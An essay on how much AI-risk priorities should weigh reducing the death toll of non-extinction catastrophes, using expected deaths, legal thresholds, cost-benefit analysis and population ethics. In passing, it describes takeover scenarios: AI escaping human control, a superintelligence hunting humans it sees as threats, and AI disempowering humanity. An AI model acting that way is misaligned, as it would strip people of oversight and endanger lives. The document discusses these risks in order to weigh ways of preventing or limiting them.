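# How much the severity of non-extinction catastrophes should count in AI risk work

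## The question: preventing catastrophes or making them less bad

Global catastrophes are disasters that do grave harm across most of the world. Examples include a full-scale nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or an event in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems escape human control and do damage everywhere at once. Some work on these risks lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens. Arms control makes a nuclear war less likely, and testing an AI model before release may keep a dangerous one out of use. Other work makes a catastrophe less bad if it happens. Food reserves keep people alive after failed harvests, and engineers who can run a power grid by hand limit the damage from a cyberattack. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funders and researchers have to decide how much making a catastrophe less severe is worth compared with preventing one.

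That decision has become more pressing for people who work on AI risk. Many of them hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority, and for years they put human extinction first. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift towards AI risks that longtermists do not expect to kill everyone, such as a few people gaining extreme power. Hutchinson's evidence is mainly her own impression, and she is unsure how much of the shift is due to good arguments rather than fashion. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with a survey of 16 people at a February meeting on existential security, who ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones). He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased.

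### The terms

Severity is how bad a catastrophe is if it happens, measured by default in deaths. Severity reduction makes a catastrophe less bad without changing the chance that it starts. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "severity" more narrowly, as one of three variables that describe the seriousness of a risk: scope (how many people it threatens), severity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. A death toll combines Bostrom's scope and severity.

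To compare outcomes that may never happen, analysts use expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Expected deaths work the same way, with a death count in place of a value. For a single catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the familiar identity:

expected loss = probability of the catastrophe × average loss if it happens

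Prevention lowers the probability of a catastrophe, while severity reduction lowers the average loss if one happens. Cutting either by the same proportion reduces expected deaths equally. For example, a 5% chance of a disaster that would kill 2 billion people amounts to 100 million expected deaths, and halving either the chance or the toll brings that down to 50 million. Anyone who ranks prevention above severity reduction in such a case needs a reason other than expected deaths.

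Extinction means that no humans are left alive. An existential catastrophe, following Bostrom's definition, is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, he lists futures in which civilisation never reaches a very high level of technology, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins its prospects. People could still be alive in each of these futures. A non-extinction catastrophe is a global disaster that some humans survive. It may or may not ruin the long-term future.

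Suppose an oppressive government used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and kept most future people in misery. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives this as a case that a definition based on extinction alone would miss. The takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI version without an acute disaster, in which people hand over one decision after another to automated systems until a large and healthy population has permanently lost its influence over the future.

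Suppose a pandemic killed 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people and the survivors rebuilt within two centuries. It would be the deadliest disaster in history but not an existential one, because humanity would keep its potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the same distinction between AI risks. It calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential.

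If an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's value, then, as Greaves points out, observers just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, since the regime might yet fall. The same is true of a war that kills billions. But people can try to estimate in advance the chance that a given catastrophe would turn out to be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of a catastrophe that ends in an existential outcome as p × (1 − Q), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability of avoiding every existential outcome once it has happened. Reducing severity does not change p, so on this accounting it matters for the long-term future only if it raises Q.

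### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for treating extinction differently from other catastrophes is a thought experiment in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two gaps is greater. He believed that the gap between the two wars is "very much greater", but thought most people would choose the gap between peace and the war that kills 99%.

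Most people think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Measured in deaths, they are right. In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million, so the first is 99 times as large. Parfit was considering how much of civilisation's possible history would be lost. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Extinction would end that history, while the survivors of a 99% war could continue it.

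Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that future people would never have. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care instead about science, art and progress towards a just world, would count the loss of future achievements. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one particular theory of value, but it does assume a long future and survivors who rebuild civilisation. If the survivors never rebuilt it, the world would lose most of its later achievements in either war, and the gap that Parfit thought so large would shrink.

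Later writers put numbers on the argument. Bostrom supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which gives at least 10^16 lives of normal length. He concludes that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives today. David Thorstad disputes this conclusion in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity will probably not last long, and its expected future is worth only four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected future is worth nearly a thousand centuries. The expected value can still be astronomical if the danger is high now and soon falls to a very low level, but Thorstad finds that hypothesis poorly supported.

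Parfit's argument already fully accounts for the value of one kind of severity reduction. If a war would otherwise kill everyone, a shelter that kept enough people alive to restart civilisation would turn Parfit's worst outcome into his middle one, without making the war less likely. Its value is clear to anyone who cares about the long-term future. The harder case is a catastrophe that some people would survive anyway, where the work changes only the number of survivors.

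### Two aims and two levels

Funders have to turn comparisons like Parfit's into a goal. In 2015, Nick Beckstead described two possible goals in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, which explained the thinking behind the Open Philanthropy Project's work on global catastrophes. The first is to minimise expected deaths. The second is to maximise long-term potential, which means choosing the strategy that best avoids bad changes to humanity's long-term path.

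Beckstead also sorted catastrophes into two levels. A level 1 event is a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, such as an extreme pandemic. A level 2 event is one that ends in human extinction. He avoided the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" because writers used them in different ways and it is hard to predict which events will do permanent damage. His two levels leave open whether a level 1 event is existential.

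People who want to minimise expected deaths will weigh each level by its probability and death toll. People who want to maximise long-term potential disagree about where to focus. Beckstead associated an almost exclusive focus on level 2 with groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, its former director, had argued that people in stocked bunkers could outlast most disasters, whereas a superintelligent machine could seek out the humans it recognised as threats. Beckstead favoured a "dual focus" on both levels, because level 1 events are much more probable and civilisation might not fully recover from one. But he allowed that AI might be an exception, because it could be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe.

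Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, doubted that human extinction is the right focus for AI risk. AI systems could carry on a technological civilisation after humans had died out, and the long-run loss would then depend on how much worse that civilisation was than the one humanity might have had. If Shulman is right, the human death toll is a poor guide to long-term value even at level 2. He also argued that level 1 and level 2 events might pose equal total threats to the future, but that the neglected opportunities for more work lie mostly at level 2, because few institutions give extinction any extra priority. Beckstead replied that both levels were about equally neglected in most fields he had examined.

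### Two programmes

Comparing particular programmes avoids the question of how large the total threat is. The two programmes below and all their numbers are invented. They cost the same, and the world's population is 8 billion.

Programme A lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Programme B deals with a separate catastrophe that has a 5% chance of happening and would kill 2 billion people. B cuts the death toll to 1 billion but leaves the 5% chance unchanged.

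In expected deaths, B is far ahead:

- A saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives.
- B saves 0.05 × 1 billion = 50 million lives.

Long-term value is the value of everything that happens after the present generations, including the lives of people not yet born. If extinction would destroy all of it, A gains 0.0001 of the future's value. B gains something only if the deaths of 2 billion people would do more lasting damage than the deaths of 1 billion. Call the share of the future's value that halving the toll preserves, given that the catastrophe happens, x. Then B matches A when

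0.05 × x = 0.0001, so x = 0.002, or 0.2%.

Above 0.2%, B is better on both of Beckstead's aims. Below it the aims conflict, and someone has to choose between them.

The size of the future doesn't change the break-even figure, since both gains are fractions of the same total, but it greatly affects how much is at stake when the aims conflict. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, A is worth a trillion future lives in expectation, far more than B's 50 million. If the expected future is worth only a few centuries, as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, the lives that B saves now weigh heavily in the comparison.

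A share of 0.2% could arise in more than one way. Suppose civilisation had a 1% chance of never recovering from 2 billion deaths and a 0.8% chance of never recovering from 1 billion, and that failure to recover would destroy everything of long-term value. B would then exactly match A. B would also match A if recovery were certain but the larger toll left all of later history 0.2% worse than the smaller one. Nobody can measure differences this small, and an informed person could reasonably put the true figure above or below 0.2%.

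A's figure is also open to doubt. It holds only if the extinction A averts would not soon have come from another cause and nothing of value would follow humanity's end. If Shulman's AI civilisation were half as valuable as a human future, an extinction that left it behind would destroy only half of the future's value, so A's gain would halve and B would need to preserve only 0.1% to match it.

### What the answer turns on

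The choice between programmes like A and B depends on four premises. One is about how to weigh deaths, which involves both whether a death counts for more when it is part of a larger disaster and how much people not yet born count compared with people alive now. Longtermists and governments may differ on this and still agree on a lot. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to longtermism, implies that governments should spend much more on guarding against catastrophes.

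B's long-term value also depends on whether survivors would rebuild. If they almost always would, whether 1 billion people had died or 2 billion, B has little long-term value beyond preventing harm that recovery would not undo. That harm matters only if the future can lose part of its value without losing nearly all of it. Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok" is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so making a future somewhat better or less bad does not count. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects the assumption behind the rule, that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible.

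The remaining premise concerns how deadly AI catastrophes would be. Muehlhauser's hunting machine would leave no survivors, so work to reduce the death toll could do little. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill holds that the human species survives in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. On his view, preparation might change how many people die in an AI takeover, though saving them would not by itself give humanity back control of its future.

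## Measuring severity by deaths, thresholds and money

People who compare catastrophes usually measure severity by expected deaths, by whether the death toll would pass some threshold, or by the monetary value of the harm. The same programme can look excellent on one measure and worthless on another, so the choice of measure can settle a dispute about priorities before anyone considers the long-term future.

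### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are p × D, where p is the probability of a catastrophe and D is its death toll. Reducing p or D by the same fraction is equally valuable, because a life saved counts the same whether the catastrophe was prevented or made less deadly.

Two programmes together may save fewer lives than the sum of what each would save alone. If a disaster has 40 million expected deaths, halving either its probability or its death toll saves 20 million lives in expectation. Doing both saves 30 million rather than 40 million, because the second programme halves only the 20 million expected deaths that remain after the first.

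Shulman and Thornley make the same point about engineered pathogens in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They suppose, for illustration, a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size ends in existential catastrophe, which makes the risk of existential catastrophe from such an outbreak 1%. Safer laboratory research might halve the first probability. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, might halve the second. Either one alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point. Prevention and severity reduction are therefore partial substitutes, and a funder who has already paid for a lot of one should expect less from the other.

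Reducing the death toll of a nuclear war can save as many lives in expectation as making war less likely. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that famine after a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman's estimate is lower, though still in the billions, partly because he thinks emergency measures are more likely to prevent mass starvation. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years at about 5%. With Rodriguez's toll, that means 275 million expected deaths. Emergency food that kept 1 billion of those people alive would save 50 million lives in expectation, as many as diplomacy that lowered the chance of war from 5% to about 4.1%.

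Some preparations also help with more than one disaster. A food reserve is useful after anything that ruins harvests, so the p in its formula is the probability that any of those events happens, whereas an arms treaty lowers the chance of one kind of catastrophe.

Expected deaths don't account for injuries or for the ages of the people killed. An attack that killed 10,000 people and blinded a million would score the same as one that killed 10,000 and hurt nobody else. A disease that mostly killed people in their eighties would score the same as one that killed as many children, though it would take away far fewer years of life. Health economists account for age by counting years of life, and Shulman and Thornley do the same in one of their calculations. They count the survival of the US population in 2033 as about 14.6 billion years of life, or about 44 years per person.

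Other losses may involve few deaths or none. Grey and Segerie list several under catastrophic AI risks: cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system, mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, and surveillance that gives authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a healthy population that has lost its influence over the future. The death toll is zero, so measured by deaths this outcome is less severe than an ordinary influenza season. The gap between deaths and total loss is wider for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war, because some of the outcomes that longtermists most fear from AI need not kill anyone.

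### Where the thresholds lie

A threshold classifies disasters by whether they reach a set size. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which collected forecasts from subject experts and from generalists with good forecasting records, defined a catastrophe as the death of 10% of the world's population, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Shulman and Thornley reserve the term "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. They also quote a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes, which included a question about pandemics that kill at least 1 billion.

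AI law uses far lower figures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

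The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two figures and list. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the governor signed this version in March 2026, and enforcement will begin on 1 January 2027.

Company policies vary more. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. OpenAI (2026) said in May of that year that the document was still the foundation of its approach. On the same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's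 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework's definition of systemic risk also refers to severe harm.

Anthropic has relied on a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research and development, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Such a threshold gives warning well before any harm and can be applied without estimating a death toll.

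| Source | Term | Line in people | Line in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Catastrophe | 10% of the population dead (800 million out of 8 billion) | – |
| XPT | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | – |
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe | At least 5 billion dead | – |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage |

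Shulman and Thornley's threshold is 100 million times as high as California's, so a legislator and a forecaster who both speak of "catastrophic AI risk" may mean very different events.

### What a threshold does to a reduction in severity

Suppose a programme cuts a pandemic's death toll from 25% of the world's population to 12.5%, saving 1 billion people in a world of 8 billion. If a catastrophe is defined by a threshold of 10% of the population killed, the programme gets no credit, because the toll is still above the threshold. A second programme cuts another pandemic's toll from 12% to 9%. It saves 240 million people, about a quarter as many, but gets full credit for preventing a catastrophe.

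Under the XPT's two thresholds, with 8 billion people alive, any death toll from 800 million to 7,999,995,000 counts as a catastrophe short of extinction. Raising the number of survivors from 10,000 to 7 billion would not change the category, but a shelter that kept 6,000 people alive when everyone else died would. That may be the right result for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future, but it is a strange one for anyone counting lives.

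Nobody knows the toll in advance, which softens the problem. A programme that halves the toll lowers the chance of passing a threshold T by the chance that the toll would otherwise have fallen between T and 2T. Suppose a disaster is equally likely to kill 5%, 15% or 40% of the population. Halving these tolls gives 2.5%, 7.5% and 20%, so the chance of exceeding 10% falls from two in three to one in three. All of the credit comes from the 15% case, although the programme saves more lives in the 40% case. If AI disasters tended to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, the toll would rarely fall between 10% and 20%, and halving it would earn almost no credit.

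The expected number of deaths exactly equals the chance of at least one death, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to the whole population. The chance of reaching a given death threshold is one term of that sum, so using several thresholds captures more of it.

A single threshold would measure severity well if the harm jumped at that point, for instance if civilisation could recover from any death toll below the line but from none above it. Round numbers such as 10% and 5 billion look more like conveniences than estimates of where such a jump would come. The legal figures look at least as arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to a legislative committee's analysis published by the California State Assembly. The final law sets it at 50, and it's hard to think of a fact about disasters that would favour one number over the other.

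The best defence of thresholds is that they were meant to tell companies when a legal duty applies, not to rank programmes. In California a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours in the ordinary case and can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Duties like these need a threshold that a company can apply beforehand and an outsider can check. California's legislators likewise told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when reviewing the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", how simple they are and whether people other than the developer can verify them.

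A low threshold also does little harm when used to trigger duties, because those duties are mostly to assess, disclose and report. They are the same for any risk of killing more than 50 people, whether the likely toll is 60 or 6 million. Some incidents must be reported whatever the death toll. For example, a developer must tell the state if it loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or suffers bodily injury.

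Forecasters have a different reason for using thresholds. A question such as "Will at least 10% of people die within five years?" eventually has a clear answer, so anyone can score the forecasts. Forecasters can also combine questions that use the same threshold. Shulman and Thornley do this with figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 33% chance that world population would fall by 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if it did. Multiplying the two gives a 7.6% chance of such a fall caused by an engineered pathogen. This is useful for estimating how likely large disasters are, but not for working out how much a funder should value a reduction in severity.

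### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

Government agencies already put a money value on deaths in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what people would pay for its effects. Shulman and Thornley apply this standard method to US spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, counting only American lives.

The method begins with the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, either by asking them or by looking at choices such as how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. California's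 two legal triggers, 50 people or $1 billion, work out at $20 million a person, although the law doesn't present this as a price.

Shulman and Thornley build their estimate of the risk mainly on Ord's figures for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

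1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a disaster that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five in nine. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

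The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's sum is Ord's 10% estimate for existential catastrophe, but humanity could lose its potential without 5 billion people dying. If only half of AI existential catastrophes were that deadly, the century's risk would fall from 17% to about 12.5%. The sum therefore relies on the disputed premise that an AI catastrophe would be extremely deadly.

Their package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The itemised total is $319.6 billion, almost all of it for biosecurity. About $176 billion would extend the pandemic and biodefence programmes in the Biden administration's 2023 budget to a full decade, and $122 billion would fund a Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States. Work on nuclear risk would get up to $10 billion, as would AI safety and governance.

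They judge that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the risk. The value follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At the low figure of $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
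4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package would still pass a cost-benefit test if the calculation left out everyone born later.

Most of the inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Also using the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio above 20. But the reduction in risk is a judgement, not an estimate derived from evidence about each measure. They ask the reader to picture a very large number of worlds like this one and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true reduction were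 0.06 points, the cautious calculation would put the benefits at about $388 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

Counting years of life also narrows the margin between the package's benefit and its cost. At $100,000 for each year of life in good health, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of about $412 billion. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often use, the benefit would be half that and less than the package's cost, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

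### Why use this instead of longtermism

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think it is a poor basis for government policy. The usual longtermist argument rests on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and many voters reject that premise. It would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government that acted on it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Such a government would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

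Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what citizens would pay. US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Their reasons are that the best measures against AI and pandemic risk save enough lives in the near term to justify their cost, and that further spending would bring steeply diminishing returns. They acknowledge that Seth Baum (2015) had already argued that efforts to prevent catastrophes can be justified without appealing to benefits in the far future.

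Cost-benefit analysis and longtermism still rank some risks differently because they give different weight to disasters that would leave most of humanity's potential intact. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is a cost-effective way to save lives but a much less cost-effective way to reduce existential risk, so it ranks higher in a cost-benefit analysis than on a longtermist's list. With a fixed budget, a longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

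### What severity reduction is worth in money

Shulman and Thornley write about prevention, but their arithmetic also applies to severity. They put a price on a fall in each person's risk of death, and a smaller toll lowers that risk just as a smaller probability does. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1.85% over the decade but preparation cut the toll from 5 billion deaths to 4.73 billion, an American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 percentage points, the same as under their package, provided Americans shared equally in the lives saved. The preparation would then be worth the same $646 billion. Cutting a toll of 7 billion by 270 million would be worth as much, although the event would still be a global catastrophe by their definition.

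Measuring severity in money also counts the benefit of limiting disasters that kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, but the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million. On that estimate, lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their package would cost. Making pandemics less severe can be valued the same way. If one such pandemic happens each century, which is about the observed rate, preparations that reliably prevented a fifth of the damage would also be worth $32 billion a year. This part of the case is better supported than any forecast about AI because it relies on a disaster that has already happened.

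A monetary measure can include some harms that a death count misses, such as lost income and damaged property. It can also reflect the manner of death. US and British guidance has recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest treating deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics the same way.

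But an ordinary cost-benefit test gives little weight to refuges, the well-equipped shelters from which a small group might rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save only a small portion of the people alive today, and the test counts little else, however much they might add to long-term value. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods" and would fund them by also counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what people would give to honour a moral commitment rather than to protect themselves. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists could raise the sum by persuading more people of their views.

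Discounting reduces the weight given to distant catastrophes of every size. At 3% a year, a life saved 100 years from now counts for about a nineteenth of one saved today, and at 7% it counts for less than an eight-hundredth. An analyst who used either rate would spend very little to reduce the harm from a disaster a century from now.

A more basic objection is that the method makes the severity of a disaster depend on who is paying, even when the disaster is just as deadly. A country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its value of a statistical life would count one twenty-fifth of the benefit, about $26 billion, against the same $400 billion cost. Even on the generous assumptions that give the United States more than $8 trillion in benefits, the smaller country would get only about $320 billion, so by this method it should refuse to pay for the package alone.

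Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost. A programme that is too expensive for any one government may be worth funding for a coalition, because the members' benefits add up while the cost stays the same. If the members could agree to pay in proportion to their benefits, the programme would pass the test for each of them. Shulman and Thornley also see a case for counting foreign lives directly, as the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

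## Whether each death counts for more in a larger catastrophe

Counting expected deaths and ordinary cost-benefit analysis both treat harm as proportional to the number of people killed, so losing 80% of people is eight times as bad as losing 10%. On a graph of badness against the share of humanity killed, this is a straight line. Philosophers and economists have defended other curves, and the choice of curve affects how much it is worth to make a catastrophe less severe. Halving the chance of a catastrophe halves its expected badness on any curve, but the effect of halving the death toll depends on the curve's shape. It removes half of the badness if the line is straight, more than half if the curve gets steeper as the toll rises, and less than half if the curve flattens.

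### A jump at extinction

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of wellbeing, so an extra good life makes the world better even though nobody would have missed it. If the survivors of any catastrophe would eventually rebuild, then the deaths of 99% of people, as in Parfit's comparison, would delay humanity's future, and only extinction would end it. The badness of a catastrophe would therefore rise steadily with the number of deaths until very few people were left, and then jump.

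How much more each death counts at extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a model in which 10 billion people live on Earth for a million years. With no other threat to humanity, extinction would prevent 10^14 future lives of a century each, or 10,000 for every person killed. But if humanity survived one disaster, it could still die out in a later one. In Thorstad's pessimistic case, a constant extinction risk of 20% per century reduces humanity's expected future to four centuries.

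At 20%, extinction prevents four future lives for every person it kills. Ignoring the harm from delay, that makes it about five times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. Parfit was still right about which of his two gaps is greater, but the step from 99% to 100% no longer outweighs everything else. If near-extinction were more than five times as likely as extinction, it would account for most of the expected harm.

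Person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it harms people who exist or will exist anyway, remove most of the jump in badness at extinction. Someone who is never born isn't harmed, so the loss of future generations doesn't count in itself. Judged by deaths alone, extinction is only about 1% worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people. A small jump may remain because many living people want humanity to continue, whether because they hope for grandchildren or because they work on projects that only later generations could finish. Extinction would harm them by defeating these aims, but the size of that harm doesn't depend on how many people might have lived in the future.

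On a person-affecting view, each death counts for about the same however large the catastrophe, so reducing severity matters as much as the expected deaths imply. Of the two programmes compared earlier, the one that halved a toll of 2 billion saved over 60 times as many lives in expectation as the one that made extinction slightly less likely, and on this view that difference is nearly all that matters. Thorstad assumes the total view in his calculations because defenders of work on existential risk usually prefer it. But he lists neutrality, the view that creating happy people is not important in itself, among the ways to resist their conclusion, and he thinks it may succeed even if the number of future lives is astronomical.

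Strict neutrality about adding people to the population gives no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be miserable, so its defenders usually make an exception for such lives. With that exception, a catastrophe that led to centuries of misery could be worse than extinction, whatever its death toll.

### How most people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people outside philosophy see a jump in badness at extinction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% killed or between 80% and 100% killed. The wording differs from Parfit's in two main ways.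 The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible, and "no catastrophe" instead of "peace" because peace has pleasant associations.

They ran the experiment with 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students at Oxford, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. They randomly assigned participants within each sample to different versions. In one version, they replaced people with zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, they kept the original outcomes but reminded participants to think about long-term consequences, and told them that humanity could have a long future if some people survived. In the last, they described a very long future without war, crime or sadness, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

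| What participants read | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, nothing more said | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras killed | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People made sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show the share of participants who thought the gap from 80% to 100% was greater, among those who gave the expected ranking. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate victims and overlook the long-term loss. More participants judged the gap from 80% to 100% to be greater when the victims were zebras or when nobody died immediately. The sterilisation evidence is weaker than the rest because the American result fell just short of statistical significance.

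The version with the excellent future said that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" after losing 80% of its people, whereas the reminder said only that recovery was possible. Its effect may have been large partly because it removed some participants' doubt about recovery, and not only because it promised happiness. Anyone who thought that 80% deaths would probably ruin civilisation had good reason to judge the gap between no catastrophe and 80% deaths to be the larger one.

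The question also can't detect a moderate jump in loss at extinction. If loss is proportional to deaths, the gap from 0% to 80% is four times the gap from 80% to 100%. Participants would choose the second gap only if they thought the end of humanity added a loss greater than the deaths of another 60% of people. Someone who thought it added as much as the deaths of half the world would have given the same answer as someone who thought it added nothing. The British and American results therefore show that few people see a very large jump without prompting, but not that most people think loss is proportional to deaths.

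*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer studies in which 66% to 70% of participants in the United States and China called extinction within 100 years a bad outcome. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. But when Americans ranked eight issues for society, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

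One experiment by Coleman and colleagues suggests that people rarely consider the difference in scale between extinction and smaller catastrophes unless something draws their attention to it. They asked Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. A second group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5%. Yet the two groups gave preventing extinction about the same priority when choosing between it and other uses of limited resources. Judgements this unstable are weak evidence about how the badness of a catastrophe should increase with the number of deaths, though they matter to a government that needs public consent.

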